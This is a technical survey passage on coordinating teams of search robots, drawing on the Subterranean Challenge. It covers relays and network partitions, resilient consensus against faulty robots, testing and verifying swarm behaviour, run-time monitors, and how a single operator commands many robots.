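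CSIRO's large robots carried five relays each in the urban contest. Afterwards the team found that they had dropped only a few, and that most data had travelled through the robots' own radios or arrived when the robots came back. It reduced the load to one relay per robot. CoSTAR's robots made more use of theirs, as the results from one field test in a Kentucky mine and three days at the final show:

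| Run | Length (minutes) | Robots | Relays dropped | Longest outage (seconds) | Farthest unbroken contact (metres) | Best robot's time in contact (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine test | 60 | 6 | 13 | 813 | 173 | 16 |
| Final, day 1 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 49 | 70 | 14 |
| Final, day 2 | 30 | 4 | 6 | 1,058 | 86 | 20 |
| Final, day 3 | 60 | 6 | 7 | 98 | 68 | 47 |

On day 2, one robot could not send anything to the base for more than 17 minutes of a 30-minute run. Some of that silence was deliberate, since a robot must lose contact to explore beyond the network. On day 1, no robot was silent for longer than 49 seconds, yet even the best-connected one counted as in contact for less than half the run. Saboia and colleagues judged contact by how little data a robot had waiting to send, and the robots had long queues that day, so a working link may still be too slow to keep the operator up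 to date.

### Robots that carry their data back

A robot out of range of the last relay can store its findings and deliver them later. CSIRO's robots each kept a database on board and regularly broadcast a list of its contents. Any robot or base station in range compared the list with its own and requested any data it was missing. One robot could therefore pass its findings to a second, which carried them to the entrance, even when the first had no connection to the base.

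This arrangement also protects data when a robot is lost. One of CoSTAR's robots got stuck out of range, and a teammate that came near enough collected its data and passed them on. Otherwise, the team would have lost everything the stuck robot had found since its last contact.

### A network partition, step by step

A network partition is a break in communication that splits a team into groups that cannot reach each other. In the urban contest, CSIRO's robots, alone or in small groups, lost contact with the base for up to ten minutes. In the following example, four imaginary robots with an auction like CSIRO's are exploring a mine with two branches, linked at the far end by an unsearched side passage. At minute 20, the robot relaying messages at the fork drives on. A and B, in the left branch, can still reach the base, but C and D, in the right branch, can reach only each other.

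1. The maps diverge. A and B add the left branch to their version and C and D add the right branch to theirs, and each pair plans with what it has.
2. Both groups award the same task. All four robots knew about the side passage before the break. A wins it in one auction and C wins it in the other. Each auction correctly chose the highest bid it received, but two robots are now on their way to the same place.
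3. The operator's display goes out of date. It still shows C and D where they were at minute 20. At half a metre per second, each could be 300 metres away ten minutes later. An order sent to C does not arrive. MARBLE's network would discard it, because it drops messages to any robot it has marked as offline, and the operator would have to send it again.
4. A and C meet in the passage and exchange what they have missed. The higher bidder keeps the task and the other robot leaves, but nothing gives back the time it spent getting there.
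5. The robots combine their records, including any objects that both groups have reported.

The last step, combining the shared pieces into a consistent map, is the most difficult. Each CSIRO robot assembled its own map of the whole site, and the pieces reached different robots in different orders. The team could not formally guarantee that the maps would agree, but in practice they were close enough when all the robots had started from the same place. When two maps conflicted, CoSTAR's robots kept the more recent entry. This is sensible if a door has since closed, but it can introduce errors if the newer entry comes from a robot that has lost track of its position.

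Duplicate reports cause similar problems. MARBLE's base station merged two reports of the same type of object if they were within 3 metres of each other. If A and C both find the same backpack, but their position errors put the reports 4 metres apart, the operator sees two backpacks and may use two of the limited scoring attempts on them. The same rule would merge the reports of two survivors lying 2 metres apart, and the operator would see only one survivor.

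Reconnection can also overload the network, because every robot has a backlog to send. On the first day of the final, CoSTAR's software required object reports to arrive in strict order. Queues grew long and stayed congested after the robots regained contact, probably because the robots were resending messages needlessly. The team dropped the ordering requirement, and the queues were much shorter on the second day, though this may be partly because two fewer robots were exploring.

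### Continue, wait or return

A robot that loses contact needs a rule for what to do next, and its designers have to choose the rule beforehand.

| Rule | Example from the Subterranean Challenge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | CERBERUS let robots explore out of range for a set time, between 5 and 13 minutes in the final | A robot that breaks down takes its findings with it |
| Wait | A CoSTAR robot that could not free itself or get up reported this and waited for instructions | The report may never arrive, so no instructions come |
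| Return | A CoSTAR robot retraced its steps after 10 minutes out of range | The robot uses up time, and the way back may have closed |

Most teams combined these rules. When a CoSTAR robot had more than 300 kilobytes of unsent data, it turned back and headed for the nearest place where it expected a strong signal. It resumed exploring once the backlog fell below 200 kilobytes. The gap between the two limits kept it from turning round every time a few messages got through. If the backlog had not shrunk after a minute there, the robot assumed that the network was congested and moved closer to the base.

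A MARBLE robot went back to report when it had three unreported objects, or when it had explored for five minutes with one. This rule works only if the robot recognises the objects it finds. In the final, MARBLE's robots passed six objects without recognising them. Pictures of three reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice them. The other three were in places with no contact, so the supervisor could not spot them, and the rule did not prompt the robots to go back and report.

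Staying in range is safer for the robots but limits the search. CERBERUS tried it in its second practice run because it wanted to keep its robots intact for the final. The robots explored less than on the day before, and the team scored six points instead of seven, though the scores are not strictly comparable because DARPA had rearranged the course in between. For the final, the team went back to time budgets and won. But a robot with 13 minutes to explore could need another 13 to return, so it could be away for up to 26 minutes of a one-hour run.

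Saboia and colleagues see a trade-off between the network and the robots' autonomy. A team can accept long outages if its robots reliably come back when they should. Wider coverage lets a supervisor step in more often, so the robots can be simpler. Stepping in is unreliable when coverage is patchy, and an order to stop is no more likely to arrive than any other command. MARBLE's supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to drive a robot down a flight of stairs by remote control and failed because the link kept dropping.

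### Messages that the robots invent

Engineers chose what the robots send each other in all these systems, but in learned communication the robots learn what to send through training. A neural network on one robot turns its sensor data into a short list of numbers, which a network on another robot uses as part of its input. The two networks train together on the reward for the whole team, so the first learns to produce numbers that help the receiving robot act well. Another output, often called a gate, can determine whether to send a message and to whom. If the reward includes a small penalty for each message, the robots learn not to send messages that would change nothing.

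A list of 32 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up 128 bytes, less than a thousandth of the size of one of CSIRO's pieces of map, so sending the list instead could greatly reduce the amount of data sent. But the list helps only with the decisions the networks were trained to make, while a piece of map can help any robot plan any route and show the operator where a wall is.

The five outdoor robots that Zhou and colleagues trained to choose different goals used learned messages of this kind. The robots' success varied with message size, but the test was too small to show how much size mattered.

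People usually cannot read these messages, because training doesn't give any one number a fixed meaning. "Passage blocked" may be spread over twenty of the 32 numbers, mixed with the robot's speed and battery level, and retraining may produce a completely different code. By contrast, a CTU-CRAS-NORLAB message contains a status code from a published list, in which 18 means that the robot has lost its position. An operator can act on that code, and an investigator can find it in the log later. A log of learned messages doesn't show whether the sender misperceived something, described it badly or was misunderstood.

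A private code also makes it harder to add a robot from another manufacturer, which would have to learn the code first. Distribution shift affects communication as well as action, since a network in unfamiliar surroundings may send numbers that its teammates were not trained to interpret. Designers can avoid much of this by training the network only to decide when to send a message, and keeping the content in a fixed, readable format. This saves less bandwidth, but people can check the messages.

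### One false report

A Byzantine robot is one that sends false or inconsistent information because of a fault or an attack. The name comes from a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Such a fault occurred late in MARBLE's final run, when one of its legged robots slipped on a wet rock and fell, and the jolt upset its estimate of its own position. The robot then added a long, winding corridor that did not exist to the team's map.

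How far an error spreads depends on how the other robots use the faulty information. In CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's system, each robot keeps a list of places still to explore and deletes a place when a teammate reports being close to it. This greatly reduces communication, but a robot with a wrong position estimate could cause its teammates to delete places that haven't been explored.

Averaging also spreads errors. Robots without a central controller often reach agreement by repeated averaging, in which each robot replaces its value with the mean of its own and its neighbours' values. Suppose that five robots, all in contact with each other, measure the temperature in a tunnel and get 10, 11, 11, 12 and 100 degrees. The first average is 28.8, far from what any of them measured. If the faulty robot keeps sending 100, the other four reach 43.0 in the second round, 54.4 in the third and more than 90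 after ten rounds.

### Discarding the extremes

If the robots drop the highest and lowest of the five readings, the remaining three average 11.3. Resilient consensus applies this idea in every round. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues set out the standard rule in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). The designer chooses a number F, the maximum number of Byzantine neighbours any robot could have. In each round, a robot collects its neighbours' values, discards the F highest of those above its own value and the F lowest of those below it, and averages the rest with its own. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all the values on that side. The normal robots eventually agree on a value within the range of their starting values, so the faulty robot cannot pull their agreed value to 100.

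This works only if the network has enough connections. To tolerate F Byzantine robots, it is sufficient that, for any two groups with no robots in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. For one Byzantine robot, the condition requires at least three outside neighbours. Five robots that can all hear each other meet it, but no smaller team can.

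A team in a tunnel is seldom connected like that. Its robots and relays tend to form a chain, in which each robot hears one neighbour in front and one behind. If one neighbour sends a higher value than the robot's own and the other sends a lower one, the robot discards both, and its own value never changes. Messages forwarded from farther along the chain could supply the missing connections, provided that the robots in between cannot alter them undetected. Digital signatures can ensure this by letting the receiver check who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it. A signed message can still be false, and a robot in the middle of the chain can still fail to pass it on.

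Discarding extremes also removes valid but unusual readings. The rule suits a quantity that all the robots measure, such as the temperature of one room. It would be dangerous in a search for gas leaks or survivors, where the one robot that reports something different may be the only one that has reached the right place.

### Excluding robots that keep sending bad data

Trimming starts afresh in every round, so it ignores how often a robot has been wrong before. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo recorded the robots' past behaviour on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger. Every robot keeps a copy, and each block of entries is linked to the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A program in the ledger distributed tokens according to what each robot contributed to a joint measurement,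 and a robot needed tokens to take part. Byzantine robots soon ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the others.

The method worked with up to 24 physical robots, and the researchers studied groups of more than 100 in simulation. This is good evidence that small robots can maintain such a ledger among themselves without a central computer supervising them, but it comes from a laboratory, and a mine would be harder. During a partition, each group extends its own copy of the ledger. When the groups meet again, the software keeps one copy and, as with the maps, has to merge in the missing entries from the other or lose them.

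### Faults that most of the robots share

Both methods assume that most robots give correct readings. If three of the five thermometers have the same fault and show 100, the readings might be 10, 11, 100, 100 and 100. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves an average of 70.3. A system that excludes unusual robots would exclude the two good ones.

Robots in a team are likely to share faults because they often run the same software and carry the same sensors. CERBERUS set its gas alarm at 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, half the level in DARPA's specification, to notice leaks from farther away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes, and later another sent 11. A vote among the robots would not have exposed the mistake, because they would all have applied the same threshold.

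Different kinds of sensors are less likely to fail together, but their readings need careful comparison. In a test that Scherer and colleagues describe, Team Explorer photographed a foggy mine with a colour camera and a thermal camera. A drill appeared only in the colour picture, and a person standing there appeared only in the thermal picture. Both cameras were working properly, but a filter that accepted only what appeared in both pictures would have left out both the drill and the person.

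## Can the behaviour of a whole team be tested before it is sent in?

Engineers can test part of a team's behaviour in advance by simulating thousands of missions, proving statements about how small teams behave and holding trials with real robots. But the number of possible situations grows much faster than the number of robots. Learned policies and mixed hardware also make it harder to rely on one team's results when sending in another.

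### Why safe robots can form an unsafe group

Suppose every robot in a team stops when another comes within a metre. Two robots that meet in a corridor will not collide, but ten that reach the same doorway may all stop and block the way out, even though each has followed its rule. The blockage is an emergent behaviour, which means that it arises from interactions between the robots and was not programmed into any of them. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that safety standards for robots deal with individual machines and do not cover emergent behaviour.

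Interactions also multiply the situations a test would have to cover. If each robot can be in one of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, ten robots have 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations of states, and their possible positions add many more.

Some group behaviour appears only above a certain size or density. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated swarms meant to move towards a light. Small swarms did not do so at all. Larger ones did, and their speed increased with size up to about 15 robots. From that size on, some runs still went well, while in others the robots kept dodging each other and hardly advanced. In a simulated warehouse, robots arriving at the same rate kept moving in some runs and jammed almost completely in others.

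If half the runs succeed fully and half fail, the average suggests a mediocre performance that no run produced. A crowded team may also work well for a while before it jams, so a short test can miss the failure. Designers who choose the team size with the best average may therefore be choosing one close to the size at which performance collapses.

### How one failed robot can hold back a swarm

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) tested the common belief that swarms tolerate failures well. Ten small wheeled robots had to reach an infrared beacon. Each could detect the beacon but not its direction. Robots that saw the beacon kept slightly farther from their neighbours than those that did not, and any robot that had not needed to avoid another for 2.5 seconds turned back towards the group. Together these rules moved the swarm towards the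 beacon, but only if it had at least five robots.

The researchers then made robots fail on purpose and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind:

| Failure | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

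A robot that has failed completely is just an obstacle, but one whose motors alone have failed still sends out its infrared signal, so its neighbours treat it as part of the group and keep turning back to it.

Bjerknes and Winfield put this into a reliability model. If a swarm of N robots needs at least k in working order, its chance of functioning after time t is

R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N,

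where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N, and p = e^(−t/M) is the chance that one robot still works. M is the average time before a robot fails, which they set at eight hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots. They set k at 90% of N, because two motor failures among ten robots often stopped the swarm.

The time t is how long the swarm needs to escape from a failed robot. Larger swarms are wider and move more slowly, so t grows in proportion to N, by 87.9 seconds per robot. Ten robots need about 15 minutes, and the formula gives a 97% chance that no more than one fails in that time. Forty robots need almost an hour, and the chance that no more than four fail is only about 50%, so adding robots makes this swarm less reliable. If M is raised to 24 hours, the swarm stays 90% reliable up to 70 robots instead of 20.

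The model extrapolates from ten robots with one set of rules and assumes that every failure is of the worst kind, so its numbers do not apply to other swarms. It still shows that a larger swarm is not automatically more robust.

### Simulation and field trials

Simulation is the cheapest way to look for such problems. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) checked how well simulation predicts the behaviour of real robots. Five robots had to collect containers in a cloakroom without blocking the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that models physics, and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

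| Average time per trial (seconds) | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone at the exit | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone | 11 | 44 |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 | 80 |

Both simulators correctly showed that the swarm would break the rule, which is a good reason to simulate first. But the detailed simulator understated how badly the swarm would break it, so a swarm that only just passes in simulation may fail in a real building. Chance may account for some of the difference, because the comparison was between ten runs and five.

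The number of trials also limits what we can conclude from a test without failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 independent runs without a failure, and as high as 45% after only five. Both figures hold only for conditions like those in the test.

Staged field trials start small and add robots, as OFFSET planned to do in steps from 50 to 250. Faults that appear early are easier to fix, and real trials include radio shadows and worn wheels that a simulator may omit. Kuckling and colleagues' results suggest caution about each increase, because a team that works at 50 may jam at 100 if the space stays the same. The type of failure tested also matters, because Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm would have looked far more robust than it was if they had only switched robots off completely.

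### Checking every case in a model

Model checking looks for failures that trials may miss. A program explores every state that a mathematical model of the team can reach, checks whether any of them breaks a rule, and if one does, gives the steps that led there. In the cloakroom model, the check found a path that put a robot in the forbidden zone at step 11. Other forms of model checking calculate how likely a failure is.

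The difficulty is the number of combinations to check. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites earlier work in which models close to the robots' actual software were feasible only for fewer than four robots. If all robots are identical, the program can record only how many are in each state, instead of which ones. This reduces the 60 million combinations in the example above to 3,003. Some methods can prove a rule for any number of robots built from the same templates. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of a rule that two robots will never be in a restricted area together.

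A proof about a model applies to the robots only as far as the model matches them. The probabilities in the cloakroom model came from the simulators, so the model also contains the simulators' errors.

### AERoS, step by step

No single method covers everything, so an assurance process sets out which evidence developers need and how it fits together. AERoS (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms) has six stages:

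1. **Scope.** Developers describe the hazards, the surroundings, the robots and the group behaviour they expect. From these they derive safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. In the cloakroom, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. If 10% of the robots lose all communication, hard collisions may rise by less than 0.1%. A safety expert reviews the limits, and the developers try them out in simulation.
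3. **Data.** They specify the test environments, the faults to include, the number of runs and the measurements that decide whether the swarm passes, and they justify these choices in a report.
4. **Design.** They create the rules for the individual robots, record the reasons for them and test the resulting group behaviour.
5. **Verification.** They check each requirement with a suitable method and log the results. A broken wheel is easier to test physically or in simulation, while model checking suits a limit on how long robots stand still.
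6. **Deployment.** They list the differences they expect between the tests and real use, then try the real robots in realistic situations, with a way to shut down the whole team.

The evidence from each stage goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The process requires developers to test the group with some robots broken, which the beacon experiment shows is essential. However, Abeywickrama and colleagues did not work through all six stages in full, and they left out robots that learn. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AERoS's parent process to learned policies, but its example is a single delivery vehicle, and it leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

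### Learned policies

A model checker needs explicit rules, which a neural network does not provide. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) therefore checked decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, in place of the trained networks. They fitted the trees to 100,000 recorded decisions by the networks, and the trees made the same choice 97.9% of the time. The networks steered identical simulated drones that exchanged coded messages and searched for three targets on a grid of 20 by 20 squares.

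Checking the whole team at once would have taken too long, so the researchers calculated the collision risk for each pair of drones and added up the results. If the figures for the pairs are right, the team's risk can't be higher than this sum. The check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. For five drones, it gave a collision risk of 0.3% per mission, below the limit of 1%.

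Farooq and Iqbal say that teams of more than seven or eight would have to be split into groups. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% per pair the sum is 1.35%, which exceeds the limit even if the team is safe. The margin may already be too thin at seven drones, because by their own worst-case estimate, errors in the figures for the pairs could add 1.68 percentage points, more than the whole limit, although they describe the total as well below it.

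The result also applies to the trees and not directly to the networks. A tree that differs from its network in 2.1% of decisions could differ at any of a mission's 200 steps. The proven upper limit on the network's collision risk is therefore 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or about 420%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. To test the networks directly, the researchers ran them through 10,000 simulated missions and found a risk of 0.2%, which is reassuring but is only evidence from simulation. The drones also started at random positions, while a rescue team starts bunched together at an entrance.

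*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) reports a method that handled more than 100 learned agents, while ordinary model checking ran out of memory at 24. However, its agents take turns in a simple game, whereas robots in a tunnel all move at once.

That difference in timing itself causes errors. Many simulators let all robots finish an action at the same moment. Real robots finish at different times, so the same actions from the same starting point can lead to different results, as *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) explains. Robots can also perform better in reality than in simulation. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a built-in protection system that the simulator lacked made real robots slow down and turn away from each other. They did better than in simulation on one task, and two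 other tasks were hardly affected. Developers therefore cannot correct for the gap between simulation and reality just by adding a fixed safety margin.

Retraining creates a different problem, because test results apply only to the version that the engineers tested. After an update, they can repeat Farooq and Iqbal's check for seven drones overnight, but they can't repeat a field trial every night. *Position* (2026) argues that policies should continue to learn in use, since robots wear out and conditions change. If a policy learns during a mission, its test results no longer apply after the first update. Freezing the policy until the robots return keeps the results valid but leaves the team less able to adapt to wear and changing conditions.

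### Mixed teams and untested combinations

Mixed teams lose much of the reduction in combinations that makes model checking practical, because the program must count each type of robot separately. If the ten robots above are two each of five types, the 3,003 combinations become about 4 million. Field trials face a similar problem. A team of eight chosen from five types can have 495 different line-ups, and every robot that breaks down during the mission creates another.

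Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, trained a policy meant to handle new combinations of robots. The policy receives a description of how much each robot can currently change its speed in every direction, instead of a label for the robot's type. They trained it with eight robots of four types and simulated teams of up to 128. With 128 robots, 98.9% finished without coming too close to another, so an average run had one or two that came too close.

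The policy handled some new types of robot better than others. When it had been trained on every type, an average of 97.7% of robots stayed safe across the tests. The figure was 98.2% with a type that could only drive forwards and had not been included in the training. When the researchers left car-like robots out of the training, it fell to 86.1%. Someone who had tested only the first new type would have concluded that the policy could handle any new type.

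Kim and colleagues also prove that the robots will not collide if the learned network meets certain conditions, but they do not prove that it meets them. Their physical test used five robots of the same model, with software that made some of them move like other types, so it did not include real differences in weight, braking or sensors.

### Watching for broken limits during the mission

A run-time monitor checks the robots' behaviour against stated limits during the mission. It does not depend on how a policy reaches its decisions, so it remains usable after retraining or a change of robots, as long as the limits still fit. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) describes a simulated drone swarm in which one rule required a drone cut off from the others to reconnect within a second.

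Monitoring each robot separately is not enough, because it can miss dangers that the team creates together. A damaged floor may hold one 55-kilogram walking robot but not four, yet each robot's own monitor would report no problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by combining monitors for the robot, the squad and the whole mission. If reports are missing, the system reports "unknown" instead of an all-clear. In simulations with lost messages, it gave no false all-clears, while a simpler central monitor did give some. If the network splits, though, the operator may see only "unknown" for several minutes.

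A shield blocks unsafe actions before a robot takes them. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that restrict each learning agent separately and a check that every combination of permitted actions is safe. The check depends on a correct model of the team and its surroundings.

Detecting a partly failed robot is harder than checking a fixed limit, and false alarms are common. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 33% when the probability of a fault was 1%. The rate fell below 10% only at a fault probability of about 35%, which is far too high for a working team. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), each robot in a fault-free swarm of 40 classified one or two of its neighbours as faulty, on average, so a team that excluded every suspect would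 soon lose healthy members. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with wear before it causes a failure, which worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost all of its tests.

Designers must also decide what the robots should do when an alarm sounds. Stopping is usually safe for a ground robot in an empty corridor, but a drone has to land somewhere, and a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the others.

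## How does one person give orders to many robots?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator needs a way to change what the robots are doing. One broad order can redirect several robots at once, which saves effort but makes the software more likely to do something the operator did not intend.

### Five levels of command

| Order | What the person decides | What the software decides | How a misunderstanding arises |
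|---|---|---|---|
| Drive one robot | Direction and speed, moment by moment | How to turn the wheels or place the feet | The picture arrives late, so the robot is no longer where it seems to be |
| Set a waypoint | Which robot goes where | The route | The point is in the wrong place, or the route crosses ground the operator wanted to avoid |
| Mark a priority area | Which places matter more or less | Which robots go there, and in what order they do the tasks | The marked area leaves out part of what the operator had in mind |
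| Call a group tactic | What the group should do, and where | Which robots take part, and their positions | The operator and the designer understand the tactic's name differently |
| Launch a mission plan | The goals and the rules | The tasks, the schedule and the robots for each task | The plan rests on an assumption that is no longer true |

*Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, by Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how CSIRO's operator in the Subterranean Challenge could use several of these levels on one screen. The robots' auction ran by default, and the operator influenced it by marking regions on a 3D map. Robots did high-priority tasks first, regardless of the normal bids. A mark could also apply to every passage leading on from the marked spot, including tunnels no robot had seen. In the final, the operator suspected a large unexplored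 space to the right of a robot called Bear, so they gave the left side low priority and the right side high priority. Bear went right and found a large cave.

The operator sometimes drew a region that did not fully cover the area they had in mind, and robots then chose tasks the operator had not intended. The screen did not show why a robot had chosen a task, so the operator had to guess whether a badly drawn region was the cause.

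Named tactics can go wrong in a different way. If CCAST's commander lets the dispatcher choose the vehicles, the dispatcher may take drones the commander was saving for the next building.

High-level commands did not replace low-level ones in the final. The four ground robots divided their running time as follows:

| Robot | Tasks chosen without the operator (%) | Tasks the operator assigned or prioritised (%) | Direct commands or teleoperation (%) |
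|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 65.8 | 4.1 | 30.0 |
| Bear (tracked) | 12.5 | 15.5 | 72.0 |
| Bluey (legged) | 14.1 | 72.8 | 13.1 |
| Bingo (legged) | 10.5 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The operator used waypoints to keep Bluey away from a railway tunnel where it had tripped in an earlier run. When the base lost contact with Bingo about 20 minutes into the final, the operator tried to restore the link by guiding Bear from waypoint to waypoint as a moving relay. That would have been difficult for an operator who could only mark regions or call tactics.

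Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, compare forms of command by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. If every robot needs its own instructions, the effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). Drawing one search region on a map takes the same effort for five robots as for fifty, written O(1), if the robots can coordinate among themselves. If they can't, the effort grows faster than n for tasks such as pushing a heavy box together, because the operator must also manage how each robot affects the others.

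### Steering a swarm

Ideally, an operator commands a swarm as a single object, so the operator's effort does not grow with the number of robots, which is written as O(1). Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to influence a swarm.

The operator can switch the robots' algorithm, for example from spreading out to gathering in one place. This is simple, but the operator must predict what the new behaviour will do in the space available. In one experiment that the survey describes, people chose between these two behaviours to cover as much of an area with obstacles as possible. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and 80% after 50 trials.

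An operator can also control a swarm less directly, by changing the algorithm's parameters. In one flocking model, each robot moves away from neighbours that are very close, lines up with those a little farther off and moves towards those farther away. Changing these distances can turn a group travelling in one direction into a rotating ring. An operator who wants a particular result may not know which parameter to change, and the survey found almost no tests of this method with human operators.

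An operator can steer a swarm by controlling a few leader robots that the others respond to. If the others can recognise a leader, they copy its heading. Otherwise, they average its heading with those of their other neighbours. Recognisable leaders generally gave operators better control, but leaders that the others could not recognise worked better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate.

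An operator can also change the environment, usually by adding virtual signals that nearby robots detect. A beacon might make any robot within range spread out. Unlike a single broadcast order, it also affects robots that arrive later. Researchers have used virtual scent trails in this way to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. In a foraging test, however, untrained operators did better choosing the swarm's behaviour directly than placing beacons.

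All four methods are harder to use once the operator splits the swarm. Three groups need three sets of orders, and the groups may interfere with each other if they meet.

In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested how much a few commands can help a person direct a swarm. They asked 24 people to herd 25 simulated swarm members into a pen in virtual reality, using a helper robot that the members moved away from, as sheep do from a dog. Participants either drove the helper with a joystick or pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop". In 90 seconds they penned about 20 members with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the workload lower with the buttons, at 9.7 against 11.9 on a 21-point scale.

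Part of the advantage came from the commands' access to the pen's location and every member's position, which the software used to work out where the helper should stand. A rescue robot would rarely have so much information. Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining it with the commands so they could step in when the swarm split or the helper circled too closely.

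### Neglect benevolence

A robot working alone usually does worse the longer its operator ignores it, but a swarm can perform better if the operator lets it settle before giving a new order. This effect is called neglect benevolence, and *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* defines it formally.

The effect arises because robots need time to agree. Suppose an operator orders three robots to head east, a compass bearing of 90 degrees, but errors in their sense of direction send them off at 60, 95 and 115 degrees. If each can observe the other two, they can average their headings and all turn to 90. In a larger swarm, where robots see only their neighbours, this takes several rounds. If the operator gives a new order before the errors have averaged out, it adds new ones, and the group may break apart.

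In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 participants each guide a swarm of 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. Participants could stop the swarm, set its heading or switch on rules that drew distant robots in and pushed crowded ones apart.

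Each participant searched under three conditions. The first had no delay. In the second, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took 10 seconds to come back, so participants waited 20 seconds to see any response. The third had the same delay but added a predictive display, which extended each robot's course in a straight line and drew a paler copy of the robot where it would be when a new order arrived.

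| Average per search | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay lowered participants' results by about three targets. With the predictive display, results did not differ significantly from those without delay, although a test with 21 people could fail to detect a small loss. The display's predictions were based on open ground and constant speed, so they would be less reliable among rubble.

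When there was a delay, participants gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But the delayed swarms also found fewer targets, so the evidence that waiting keeps a swarm together is stronger than the evidence that it improves the search.

Operators also need to know when they have waited long enough. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to approximate the best moment to give a new order. Displays that show the robots' progress towards agreement could help them.

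### Operator screens

A screen for many robots has to show which one needs attention without hiding the rest. CSIRO's screen used colours for each robot's condition, and the system spoke warnings and errors aloud, so the operator could look at pictures of possible finds at the same time. When a robot came back into contact, the system played the messages missed while it was out of contact, and the operator learned to treat them as a sign that the link was back.

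Team CoSTAR automated part of the operator's job. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, an assistant that schedules the steps for preparing and launching robots. Four robots needed about 60 such steps. In the 2020 urban contest, a crew member had guided the operator through them with paper checklists. An early version of Copilot listed the steps, so the operator had less to remember, but the operator still had to start most of them and confirm that they were done, which added clicks.

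The later version ran many steps automatically. It checked the conditions before and after each one, retried failed steps and revised the schedule about every 1.5 seconds. The operator still made the go or no-go decision before it sent a robot into the course.

In a preliminary run at the 2021 final, CoSTAR deployed six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the urban contest, it had needed more than five and a half minutes for each robot. The team had also changed its screens, robots and procedures in between, so Copilot does not account for the whole improvement.

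The new screen, inspired by strategy games, put the map, robot status and object reports in one place. The designers aimed to cut the time to review a report from about 90 seconds to 15. The operator could then check nearly six times as many reports in the same time, so the designers could set the detectors to flag less certain finds. But in the deciding run, the operator sometimes went back to the old software because the new screen did not show the robots' maps of risky ground.

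### A mixed-reality table

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset and sees a miniature 3D model of the site, with the drones, their routes and the surfaces they have scanned. A flat map and a status list appear beside it. The operator can leave a drone on autopilot, move its waypoints in the model or fly it by hand using its camera.

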